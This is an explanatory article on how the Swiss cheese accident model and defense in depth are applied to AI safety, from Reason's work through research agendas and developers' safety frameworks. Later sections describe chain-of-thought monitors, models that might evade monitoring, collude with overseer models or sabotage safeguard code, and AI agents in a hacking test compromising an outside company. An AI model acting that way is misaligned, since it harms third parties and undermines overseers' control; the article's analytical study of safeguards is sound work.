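# The Swiss cheese metaphor in machine learning and AI safety

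## What is the Swiss cheese model?

The Swiss cheese model is a way of picturing how accidents happen in systems with many protections. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and each weakness in it is a hole. Harm occurs only when the holes in successive slices line up and leave a clear path from a hazard to its victims. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model between 1990 and 2000 from his work on industrial and transport disasters, and it became popular in aviation, medicine and the oil industry. Since about 2021, people working on AI safety have borrowed it too. They use it, or the related phrase "defense in depth", to argue that several imperfect safeguards around an AI system can together give protection that none of them gives alone. The model already had more than one meaning before it reached AI, and the strength of this argument depends partly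 on those earlier meanings.

### Slices, holes and where the holes come from

Reason published the best-known version in *Human error* (2000), a three-page article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*. He wrote that hazardous technologies have many layers of defense, including alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons, pilots and control-room operators, and written procedures. These layers mostly work very well, but each has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A nurse who reads every label with care may misread one at the end of a double shift, and an alarm protects nobody while a technician has it switched off. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is sound in that place at that moment. An accident requires holes in many slices to line up, even if only briefly.

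Reason traced the holes to two sources. An active failure is an error or rule violation by someone at the front line that has an immediate effect. At Chernobyl, for instance, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or procedure writers created earlier, and it can lie unnoticed for years until it contributes to an accident. Some latent conditions, such as fatigue and short staffing, make front-line errors more likely. Others are long-lasting holes in the defenses, such as alarms that staff don't trust or procedures they can't follow. According to Reason, nearly all accidents involve both active failures and latent conditions.

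*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes one of the cases behind this view, the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987. The crew left harbor with the bow doors open, which was an active failure. But they were also understaffed and overworked, and management was pressing them to keep to a tight schedule for docking at Dover. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship low at the bow. An inquiry that considered only the open doors would have found somebody to blame but missed most of the causes.

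In 2000, Reason drew practical advice from this by comparing active failures to mosquitoes. People can swat them one at a time, but more will come. He wrote that it is better to build more effective defenses and drain the swamps where the mosquitoes breed, meaning the latent conditions. Latent conditions are also easier to target because an inspector can look for a bad procedure before anything has gone wrong, whereas nobody can foresee exactly which mistake a tired person will make.

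Reason's 1990 paper supported the claim that latent conditions matter more with an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The analysis listed 387 root causes. Reason wrote that operators had initiated about 8 percent of them, and he attributed most of the causes to maintenance or management decisions. The 8 percent figure is uncertain because he seems to have counted only failures to follow procedures. Those failures made up 16 percent of human performance problems, which were 52 percent of all root causes, so they account for about 8 percent of the total. Adding every case of missing knowledge and miscommunication would still raise the operators' share to only about a fifth, so his main point holds.

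### From planes to cheese

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history and defense of the Swiss cheese model, traces it to a drawing made on a paper napkin in a pub one evening in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a set of overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes; the comparison to cheese came later.

The figure in Reason's 1990 paper has five such planes, one behind another. They stand for an organization's top decision makers, line management, the preconditions for work (reliable equipment and skilled, alert staff), the productive work itself and, last, the defenses. Only the defenses are protections in the ordinary sense. The other four are parts of any enterprise that makes or moves something, and Reason included them to show how a poor decision at the top leads to an unsafe act at the bottom.

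Reason redrew the figure several times. A 1993 version has a path from management decisions straight to the defenses, because accident reports had shown that a catastrophe can happen without a front-line error. On Wreathall's advice, he also replaced "latent errors" with "latent conditions", since a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. By 1997 the slices stood only for defenses, and the workplace and organizational causes had moved to another part of the drawing. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason didn't make full use of it until 2000, when he wanted something simple for medical readers who knew less about the study of human error than people in aviation or nuclear power.

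The 2000 figure shows only a row of slices with holes, an arrow through them, and the words "hazards" at one end and "losses" at the other. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, compared it with earlier versions and judged it to be the 1997 drawing without the causal pathways. Larouzee and Le Coze note that Reason's text separates active failures from latent ones, while his figure does not. Readers who see the figure without the article therefore don't learn why the holes are there. Safety scientists have aimed most of their objections at this version.

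### Explaining accidents and stacking barriers

People use the Swiss cheese model both to explain accidents and to design defenses, and writing on AI often doesn't separate the two uses. Accident investigators start with a harm that has happened and work back through the defenses that failed to the decisions that weakened them. Designers start with a hazard and add barriers until it seems unlikely to get past them all.

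*Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), shows how easily an explanation of accidents can turn into a recipe for preventing them. It begins with findings from analyses of major accidents but then treats each slice as a barrier against one particular hazard. For surgery on the wrong side of the body, the slices include a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a second protocol for checking the record and the mark in the operating room. These precautions are sensible, but a hospital could adopt all three and still schedule so many operations that the staff rush every check. The three slices leave out the schedule, which Reason's 1990 figure would place under management, well before the defenses.

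A designer can follow the recipe without considering latent conditions or noticing that they are missing, because it requires only a list of barriers and a rough idea of how often each one fails. If a latent condition appears at all, it appears as a hole, and the obvious response is to plug the hole or add another slice behind it. For example, a cut in the training budget might weaken three barriers. The designer would see three separate holes and may repair each one without discovering that the budget cut caused them all.

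Perneger's survey gives some idea of how much of Reason's theory people see in the figure alone. He showed it without labels to people who worked mainly in health-care quality and safety, and analyzed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model well. Of these, 72 percent agreed that a slice is a barrier that protects patients, but only 33 percent agreed that a hole can be a latent error, and 20 percent that it can be an unsafe act. When he asked how to make the system safer, 89 percent chose plugging a hole and 32 percent chose adding a slice. The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers and Perneger largely decided for himself which answers counted as correct. Still, most of these respondents used the model at work without seeing latent conditions in it.

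The recipe is still a fair use of the model, since Reason himself called for more effective defenses. But he did not think that adding more of them would be enough. In 1990 he warned that "engineering fixes" could no longer solve the problems that remained in well-defended systems, and that elaborate defenses make a system opaque to the people who run it. The picture reached the general public with little of that warning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a popular redrawing turned the slices into personal and public precautions, such as masks, distancing and testing.

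### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means using several protections so that safety does not rest on any one of them. It is an older idea than the Swiss cheese model, and it is a principle for building systems, whereas the model is a picture of how they fail. The phrase comes from the military. A history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes back to the trench systems of the First World War, in which armies dug several lines of trenches so that an enemy who took the first would still not break through. The Manhattan Project brought the metaphor into nuclear work, where it appealed to the people responsible for the safety of the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two more lines of defense also failed. NRC (2016) treats that passage as central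 to how defense in depth has been practiced since.

Nuclear engineers later spelled the principle out in detail. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

- conservative design and high-quality construction, to prevent abnormal operation;
- control and surveillance systems, to catch deviations early;
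- engineered safety features, for the accidents that the designers planned for;
- further measures on site, for severe accidents beyond those;
- emergency response outside the plant, once radioactive material has escaped.

The advisory group attached conditions that the Swiss cheese picture does not show. The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. Fire, flooding and earthquakes need special attention, because any one of them can both start an accident and disable the means of dealing with it. Having several defenses does not justify running a plant while one is missing. In its short definition, *Defense-in-depth*, the regulator (NRC) also calls for layers that are "independent and redundant". The term has been used more loosely than these texts suggest, however. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, written for the NRC, Drouin,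 Wagner and colleagues (2016) concede that it "has not always been used or defined consistently".

The Swiss cheese model grew out of defense in depth. Wreathall came from the nuclear industry, and the planes he drew on the napkin represented defense in depth as he knew it. Reason used holes to explain how systems built on that principle still fail. Each idea therefore includes something the other lacks. Defense in depth, in its nuclear form, requires the layers to be independent, which would also allow an engineer to multiply their failure rates together. Reason's model includes latent conditions. A writer who treats the two names as synonyms may leave out both the independence requirement and latent conditions.

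### The slices around a chatbot

In AI, the slices are safeguards, which are any technical or organizational measures meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. To see the main ones, suppose someone wants a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent.

The earliest safeguard is the release decision, made months before that person types anything. The developer tests how much the new model could help a poisoner, then decides whether to offer it to everyone, to selected customers or to nobody. This safeguard is part of governance, the rules and decisions through which an organization or a government controls what developers build and offer.

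If the developer releases the model, the person next faces access controls, which determine who may use it and for what. The company may require an account, close the accounts of people who have broken its rules, or reserve its most capable model for customers whose identity it has checked. Once the person has access and sends the request, it goes to an input filter, which blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. A filter is a separate component, often itself a learned model.

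A request that gets past the input filter goes to the chatbot's main model. This began as a base model, a large model trained to predict text, which will continue a passage about poisons as readily as any other. The developer then gave it refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so it should decline this one. If it answers anyway, an output filter screens the answer and can stop it before the person sees it.

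Each of these safeguards has holes in Reason's sense. A filter may miss a kind of request that was not in its training examples, refusal training may not carry over to an unfamiliar situation, and an identity check does not stop a customer who gives his real identity and means harm. The holes also move, because some may close and others open each time the developer retrains the model or updates a filter.

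The release decision doesn't fit well in this row because it covers every request at once, whereas a filter handles one at a time. The people who make it often also decide how long testing lasts and how much money goes into the filters. In Reason's 1990 figure, they would be in the first plane, where latent conditions begin. If they cut testing short to meet a launch date, the input filter, refusal training and output filter may all be deployed with the same undetected weakness, yet a diagram with the release decision as another slice would show it as extra protection.

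## How did the picture enter machine learning research?

In 2020 a team of roboticists and social scientists used the Swiss cheese model to explain an accident, much as Reason had. By 2025 AI researchers had also used it to present a research agenda, a set of practices for companies and a plan for software. The slices stand for something different each time, and the picture supports a different argument. Other writers may have applied the model to AI earlier.

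### An accident with a care robot

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) wanted accidents with robots in homes, hospitals and streets to be investigated as rigorously as plane crashes. They proposed that every such robot carry an "ethical black box", which, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would store what the robot sensed, decided and did. They described the Swiss cheese model as one of the most widely applied accident models. In their account, the layers run from the front line to the regulator and include backup systems, emergency alarms, operator training, management decisions and legal requirements. An investigator looks for weaknesses in these layers and asks why they arose, which leads to latent conditions.

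They tried their method on an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman in a retirement complex, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips and falls. Her assistance robot should call for help but doesn't. A neighbor finds her on the floor some time later, and a paramedic notices the robot wandering around the flat.

The robot could have learned of Rose's fall in four ways, but all four failed, for reasons that at first seem unrelated. Rose was too weak to call out to a robot more than two meters away. The robot's own sensors were almost certainly damaged, because a cleaner had been wiping it with disinfectant, as the complex required. The sensors in the flat could have sent a signal, but the wireless link between the robot and the hub that connected the flat's devices kept dropping out. And Rose had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet.

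The black box records pointed to the hub. Without its link to the hub, the robot probably didn't know where Rose was, so it was too far away to hear her. The flat's sensors and the bracelet also sent their data through the hub, so the bracelet would have been useless even if she had worn it. Even if the robot had heard or sensed the fall, it could not have raised the alarm without the connection. Winfield and colleagues wrote that this reliance on the hub accounts for a whole set of holes lining up. Engineers call a shared weakness that makes several layers fail together a common cause.

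The team's top priority is therefore a backup link through the mobile phone network. Next, a robot that loses its connection should alert a maintenance engineer. Rose's robot had been asking aloud for help with its connection, and she probably hadn't understood the problem. The team also wants the hub to make emergency calls by landline, so that the bracelet no longer depends on the robot. Better microphones, a daily reminder about the bracelet and talking to the cleaner are lower priorities. A designer who thought only about adding slices might have bought a fifth sensor and connected it to the same hub.

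The case is fictional, so it can't show how often robots fail in this way, and the team chose the facts that make the holes line up. It does show what the model can do when people use it to look for causes. The team planned to try the method on three staged accidents, with real robots and with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators.

### A footnote on defense in depth

In July 2021 the model appeared in advice to people who wanted to work on AI policy. The advice came from Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) wrote that people with years of experience in the field still disagreed about which goals were worth pursuing, and even about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. His suggestions for newcomers included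 studying how other high-stakes industries use defense in depth.

In a footnote, he listed 18 fields that have applied the idea, from nuclear reactors and chemical plants to mines and hospitals. For aviation and oil rigs, he cited work on the Swiss cheese model. He listed the model again among concepts related to defense in depth, some of them nearly identical to it.

Muehlhauser then gave 17 examples of layers for a high-stakes AI project. They include secure hardware to keep thieves from copying a trained model, locks on its use like those on nuclear weapons, background checks on staff, investor vetting and a whistleblowing policy. Only two of the 17 deal directly with the model: human supervision during and after training, and technical methods for gaining confidence in a system's properties. Another layer is spot checks on whether people are using all the others properly.

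Muehlhauser called the layers "partially-overlapping" and did not argue that they would provide any particular degree of safety. He cited the nuclear advisory group's 1996 report, which requires levels of defense to be independent, but did not apply that condition to his AI examples. Those layers could easily share a weakness, such as a shortage of money. This hardly matters in a reading list for newcomers, but it would matter to a company that measured safety by counting its layers.

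### Research areas as slices

Two months later the picture appeared in a research agenda for machine learning. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, came from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. They captioned one of their figures "A Swiss cheese model of ML Safety research", and its layers are the four problems on their agenda:

- robustness, which means building models that withstand attackers and unusual events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down;
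- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse, knowing when to trust a model's output and finding hidden functions, such as a backdoor in a face-recognition system that admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry;
- alignment, which means building models that pursue human values, even though these are hard to specify and easy to confuse with something more measurable;
- systemic safety, which means using machine learning to protect the setting in which people use it, for instance by finding flaws in software or improving the forecasts that political leaders rely on.

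Hendrycks and colleagues argued that safety requires research on all four problems. Solving alignment would still leave much of the work on the other three. Even a model with exactly the right objective could go wrong in a situation unlike anything in its training. An attacker could fool it or take over the computer it runs on, and its operators would still have to watch for misuse and unexpected abilities.

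They did not discuss how to divide a research budget, but their argument bears on that question. If every line of research leaves gaps that another can cover, it makes sense to fund several at once rather than look for one that could make the rest unnecessary and put most of the money there. The failure of one program then doesn't make the others worthless. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a later essay, similarly argues against waiting for an AI scientist to solve the problem with "one brilliant idea". It predicts that safety will come from defense in depth, "the 'Swiss cheese' approach", and from a lot of work on safety infrastructure before and after deployment.

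This is a good reason to support more than one kind of research, but it doesn't help determine how much support each should get, or whether a fifth area would be worth more than extra work on the existing four.

A research area also doesn't protect anyone until developers apply its results. Reason's alarms and procedures are already in place when a hazard arrives, whereas a paper on detecting unusual behavior has no protective effect until a developer builds a detector, installs it and keeps it running. According to the figure's caption, pursuing several lines of research "creates multiple layers of protection", which leaves out these steps.

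Hendrycks and colleagues warned in their introduction that competition can push companies into taking shortcuts. Their example was Boeing, which made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors and also pressured inspectors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. In Reason's terms, competitive pressure is a latent condition, and it could keep a company from using the results of all four kinds of research. It isn't one of the four problems, so it doesn't appear in the row of slices. Reason's 2000 article likewise covers more in its text than in its figure. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that policy and governance would be essential to safe deployment, but they concentrated on technical work because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

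The four areas depend on one another more than a row of separate slices suggests. For example, developers can train a model toward human values by having a second neural network score its behavior. Training then rewards the model for finding and exploiting errors in the scoring, so the second network has to withstand something much like an attack. This kind of alignment therefore requires robustness. Monitoring does too, since a detector that intruders can deceive is of little use.

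Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged this when they called the problems "interconnected and interdependent". This dependence strengthens their case for working on all four, because progress on one helps with the others. But it weakens the comparison with cheese, in which a slice is supposed to hold when its neighbor fails. They themselves called the figure a "highly simplified model".

### The practices of a company

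Two years later, Hendrycks used the picture again, with different co-authors and for a different purpose, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written at the Center for AI Safety for a general audience. The Swiss cheese model appears in the chapter on organizational risks, which explains how an AI developer could cause a disaster by accident, even without a malicious user or pressure from competitors.

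Here the slices are safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency. Red teaming means having people play the attacker to find weaknesses. Anomaly detection means spotting unusual behavior or patterns of use, and transparency means making the inner workings of AI systems understandable to the people who oversee them. The 2021 agenda also included anomaly detection, under monitoring, but as something for researchers to improve rather than something for a company to operate, as it is here.

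Hendrycks and colleagues recommended the model as a "safe design principle" and equated it with defense in depth. They wrote that the strengths of one layer make up for the weaknesses of another, keeping overall risk low. They gave no measurements to support this claim, though it is plausible if the layers have different weaknesses. They asked for diverse measures but did not explain how a company could tell whether its own were diverse enough.

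Only some of the five slices are barriers to a hazard. Information security can stop a thief, and a detector can raise an alarm, but a red team finds holes that others must repair. Whether they do depends largely on safety culture, meaning how seriously people throughout the organization take safety.

A short story in the same chapter illustrates the problem. The chief risk officer of an AI company warns that its last model showed worrying hacking abilities, and that the company's protections against misuse are too weak for a much more capable model. The other executives aren't concerned, and the company releases the new model. A fairly inexperienced hacker uses it to attack a large bank and gets further than any previous hacker. The company blocks that kind of help but makes no fundamental improvements. The risk officer asks the company to delay the next model, loses the argument again and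 resigns, bound by an agreement not to criticize the company. Terrorists then use the next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

In the Swiss cheese figure, the executives' complacency would be a hole in the slice for safety culture, but in the story it damages other slices too. It leaves the protections against misuse too weak, and the agreement that silences the risk officer keeps outsiders from learning that anything is wrong. Reason would have called the complacency a latent condition. The repair after the attack on the bank is a good example of what he meant by swatting mosquitoes.

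The chapter does contain some of what the figure lacks. In a passage on thinking like an attacker, Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned "correlated failures", which occur together more often than they would by chance. In their advice to companies, they listed defense in depth alongside several other principles, including redundancy, by which they meant having no single point of failure, and loose coupling, which keeps a fault in one part from spreading to the rest. A company that followed all this advice would come close to meeting the conditions that nuclear engineers set.

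### Guardrails around an agent

Software researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, turned the slices into components of a program. In August 2024, *Towards AI-Safety-by-Design* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on runtime guardrails, which are safeguards that act while an AI system is running, without mentioning Swiss cheese. The revised version, *A Taxonomy of Multi-Layered Runtime Guardrails for Designing Foundation Model-Based Agents* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), added the metaphor and put it in the new subtitle. It also narrowed the subject to agents, which are systems that use a large model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database.

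Both versions report the same review, and its numbers did not change when the revised version introduced the Swiss cheese model. A search of four databases returned 1,733 papers. The team discarded 108 as duplicates, editorials and the like, then 1,524 under their exclusion criteria and 80 that did not meet their inclusion criteria, which left 21. A manual search added 15, and a final check reduced the total to 32. The only change to the search terms was that "agents" replaced "systems". In both versions the terms cover foundation models and guardrails but not layers or combinations. In the revised version the team also scored studies on how well they evaluated guardrails at different layers of an agent, but the total stayed at 32. The review is therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of guardrail that researchers have proposed, but it was a poor way to look for evidence that several guardrails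 together catch what one of them misses.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues used these studies to build a taxonomy of the choices that a designer faces. It includes 14 qualities that guardrails should protect or have, such as privacy, fairness and adaptability, and 13 actions that guardrails can take. For example, a guardrail might block a request, remove personal data from it, flag a transaction for review, ask a person to approve a decision or isolate a component that somebody may have tampered with. Some guardrails follow fixed rules, which suit stable conditions but may miss new kinds of harmful content. Others use a learned model, which can adapt but may need a lot of data and computing power, and some combine the two.

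The team then designed a general architecture for an agent with built-in guardrails. Each slice of cheese is a guardrail for a quality (such as privacy), a stage of the agent's work, a component of the agent, or some combination of these. The stages are the user's prompt, the intermediate results and the final results. The components include the agent's goals, memory, plans and tools, the large model itself, and any other agents it deals with. The team's examples are a privacy guardrail for prompts and a security guardrail for tools.

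Suppose a clinic asks an agent to write to patients who have missed an appointment. One guardrail would check the request, and another would limit which records the agent can look up. Others would check its plan, control its use of email and check each letter before it goes out. A separate monitoring system would record all this and could activate further guardrails when needed.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues wrote that the holes in these layers "are positioned differently across layers", so that one layer often covers the gaps in another. They presented no test of this and placed operational validation of the architecture outside the scope of their paper. They cited a 2024 review for the Swiss cheese model instead of Reason.

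With this architecture, the statement could be true or false in the clinic, because the position of the holes depends on how the clinic builds the guardrails. A request to write to patients contains no diagnosis, so a check on the request will find nothing wrong, but if the agent later mentions a diagnosis, the check on the finished letter may catch it. If the guardrails on the records and the letters both use the same learned model to detect sensitive information, however, and that model doesn't recognize the clinic's abbreviation for an HIV test, the abbreviation will pass through both.

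Another problem with sorting slices by quality is that in Reason's picture, the slices all stand between the same hazard and the same victims. A fairness guardrail and a security guardrail deal with different hazards, so neither is a backup for the other. If the clinic's agent picks an email tool with a security flaw, a check for biased language won't help. Some of the 13 actions also have little to do with stopping harm. For instance, a user may send the same request several times in parallel and keep the best answer, which mainly improves the service.

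The number of slices also depends on how one counts them. The architecture has three stages and ten kinds of component, and the team named seven qualities to protect. A designer who paired every quality with every stage and component would have 91 places to put a guardrail. But a single learned model could serve as the guardrail in many of them, so a long list of guardrails is not evidence of strong protection. The plan is still useful as a checklist, since a designer who has thought only about prompts and answers may find that nobody is checking the agent's memory.

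### One picture, three claims

The slices in the picture can stand for research areas, company practices or pieces of software. Each use involves a different claim, and evidence for one does little to support the others, even though the picture looks equally convincing in all three cases.

Supporters of a research portfolio expect work on several problems to yield protections that cover one another's gaps, but nobody can check this until the work has produced methods that people use. A claim about an organization's current practices is also hard to test, because it concerns how people behave under pressure. Testing it would require incident reports and audits from many companies, including some with weak practices. A software pipeline is much easier to examine, because testers can send it many harmful requests and record which ones each guardrail misses.

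The three claims need not all be true at once. Research on all four of the 2021 problems could go well while a particular company ignored the results. A company with an excellent safety culture might still run two filters that miss the same requests. Even the best filters don't help once a thief has copied the model and runs it without them.

| Text | Date | What the slices stand for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
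| Winfield and colleagues | 2020 | Defenses from the front line to the regulator | To explain why a robot failed to raise the alarm |
| Muehlhauser | July 2021 | Protections around an AI project, with 17 examples | To suggest what newcomers to AI governance should study |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | September 2021 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, as research areas | To argue for research on all four problems |
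| Hendrycks and colleagues, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | 2023 | Safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency | To recommend practices to AI developers |
| Shamsujjoha and colleagues | 2024, revised 2025 | Guardrails sorted by quality, stage of work and agent component | To guide the design of software for agents |

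## How do AI developers use the layered picture?

AI developers use the layered picture to justify releasing a model that could do serious harm. Their own documents rarely mention cheese and refer instead to "defense in depth" or simply to layers. Developers link these layers to the question of whether the remaining risk is small enough, which Reason's figure doesn't address.

### The phrase without the cheese

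OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a page of principles, says that probably no single measure will make AI safe. The company borrows the idea of layering from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars, and aims to arrange its defenses so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". Some of these defenses are part of training, in which the model learns safety values, which instructions to follow when they conflict, and how to withstand hostile prompts. Others are outside the model, such as monitoring after release, watching public sources for signs of trouble, and information security.

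The claim that all of these defenses would have to fail is too strong because, like the guardrails in the Data61 architecture, they don't all face the same hazard. One failure might be enough for a thief to copy the model. OpenAI also made the more modest claim that stacking layers lowers the odds of an attack getting through, which is much easier to defend.

Safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, use the phrase "defense in depth" more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it is only a heading for computer security measures such as encryption and separated networks, though OpenAI's announcement of the framework connected its planned reports on safeguards with "our principle of defense in depth". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses the phrase only for security and calls its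 measures against misuse a "suite of safeguards". Anthropic applied the phrase to misuse in its plans for more dangerous models, describing four main layers: access controls, filters that check requests and answers as they pass, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

OpenAI wrote about layers again in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated as having critical hacking ability. It published *Path to Astra* (2026) two days before the release and *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of the release. None of the five documents in the table uses the Swiss cheese metaphor.

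| Document | Wording | Safeguards named | On layers failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment* | "Defense in depth", for safety as a whole | Several kinds of safety training, monitoring, public-source intelligence, information security | Nothing |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | "Defense in depth", for security only | Refusal training, monitoring, access rules, security controls, and others against a misaligned model | One warning, about models that can get past monitoring and containment |
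| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | "Defense-in-depth", for security only | Safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching, user verification, bug bounties, security | One warning, about stolen or altered models |
| OpenAI, *Path to Astra* | "Layers" | Refusals, filters, later detection of abuse, restricted access, alignment training, monitoring of the model's actions | Nothing |
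| OpenAI, *Safety overview* | An "additional layer" | Much the same as *Path to Astra* | Nothing directly, but it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor |

The two short warnings in the last column are important. Google DeepMind wrote that anyone who obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) may be able to remove any safeguard built into the model or deployed with it. OpenAI wrote that a model able to get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) could undermine OpenAI's ability to deal with all other risks. OpenAI also watches for models that might collude with the models overseeing them or plant flaws in the safeguards' code.

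These are common causes, so both companies know that a single weakness can defeat several layers. But they treat each cause as a special danger with its own remedy. Neither framework includes a general requirement for independent layers like the one the nuclear advisory group made in 1996.

### Five practices and one model

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report of August 2026 from a research organization that studies AI governance, sorts current practice into three levels. It concerns misuse by people outside governments, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its five practices are:

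- filtering the training data, at the level of the model, so that the base model never reads certain dangerous material;
- further training of the model after that, including refusal training;
- monitoring, at the level of deployment, to detect people who misuse the model;
- access control, also at the level of deployment;
- evaluations before release, at the level of governance, to find out what the model can do.

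Filtering the training data and training the model to refuse are worth combining because they should fail for somewhat different reasons. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a clever prompt may still extract it. If filtering keeps the model from learning a dangerous recipe, the model can't recall it, though it may be able to work it out or look it up online.

GovAI presents evaluations as a way to inform the decision to release a model, the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards, not as a barrier. This avoids counting the release decision as another slice. But if testers underestimate a model's knowledge of poisons, the company may choose filters and access rules that suit a less dangerous model. Those safeguards may then be too weak even if each works as planned.

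The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes safeguards for the most advanced models as "nascent" and documents their known limitations. It leaves out organizational security, risk governance and safety culture. That is reasonable for a technical report, but Reason would have looked for latent conditions there.

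OpenAI combined these practices for its Astra model. According to the company, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI used three layers of protection against criminal use of this ability: the model's own refusals, filters around the model, and later detection of abusive users. It also limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers at first. The model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

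Other safeguards are meant to deal with unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its assigned task. It also runs monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and automatically stop suspicious actions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI's willingness to accept that overhead suggests that the layer is not just for show, but overhead that large also gives a company under pressure a reason to cut back.

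Among its layers of defense, OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehavior by its models, and it hopes that future models will be aligned well enough never to trigger the monitors. But if a monitor never triggers, its owner can't tell whether it still works, so someone would have to keep testing it with deliberate attacks. The 2025 framework helps somewhat, because OpenAI dropped its emphasis on safety drills in favor of continuous red teaming.

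By November 2026 OpenAI had extended the idea to the whole life of a model. Under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle", OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment once the public can use it. Each stage needs its own safeguards, but adding up those from all three would exaggerate the depth at any one stage. For example, a research sandbox doesn't stop a customer's harmful request a year later.

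An incident earlier in 2026 shows why each stage matters. AI agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested its safeguards against the incident and believes that the ones it was using for its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the company already had layers that would have worked but hadn't applied them to these agents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. The nuclear advisory group's rule against running a plant with one of its defenses missing applies fairly well here.

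### From several safeguards to a release

OpenAI's general statement starts from the premise that no single measure is likely to be enough. *Path to Astra* concludes that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The premise alone can't support that conclusion, because it is equally true whether the safeguards are poor or excellent. A developer also needs a standard for acceptable risk and evidence about how much harm gets past all the safeguards together.

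The *Preparedness Framework* sets out how OpenAI is supposed to take this step. Staff list the plausible ways a model could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. They choose safeguards against each one, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, with an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then recommends for or against release. The chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

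When the danger is a malicious user, OpenAI can argue that users can't get the harmful ability out of the model, that monitors will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access can be trusted. The framework requires "one or more" of these claims for each known route to severe harm. A single claim can therefore formally be enough, which is less than defense in depth ordinarily requires.

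OpenAI rightly describes the monitors' job as stopping people when the model has already failed to refuse. These cases may be harder to detect than most harmful requests, since a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitor. But OpenAI suggests testing each monitoring mechanism by attacking it and measuring how much it detects. This test wouldn't necessarily reveal a monitor that does well on harmful requests in general but badly on the ones the model fails to refuse.

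According to the framework's list of changes, OpenAI used to repeat its tests of dangerous capabilities on the model with its safeguards in place, but came to consider this approach "flawed" and now assesses each safeguard more closely instead. The old approach probably was flawed, because ordinary capability tests involve little effort to get around the safeguards, so a low score may only mean that nobody attacked them. But assessing each safeguard doesn't by itself show how they work together. OpenAI does promise on its page of principles to run tests "end-to-end" as well as on single components.

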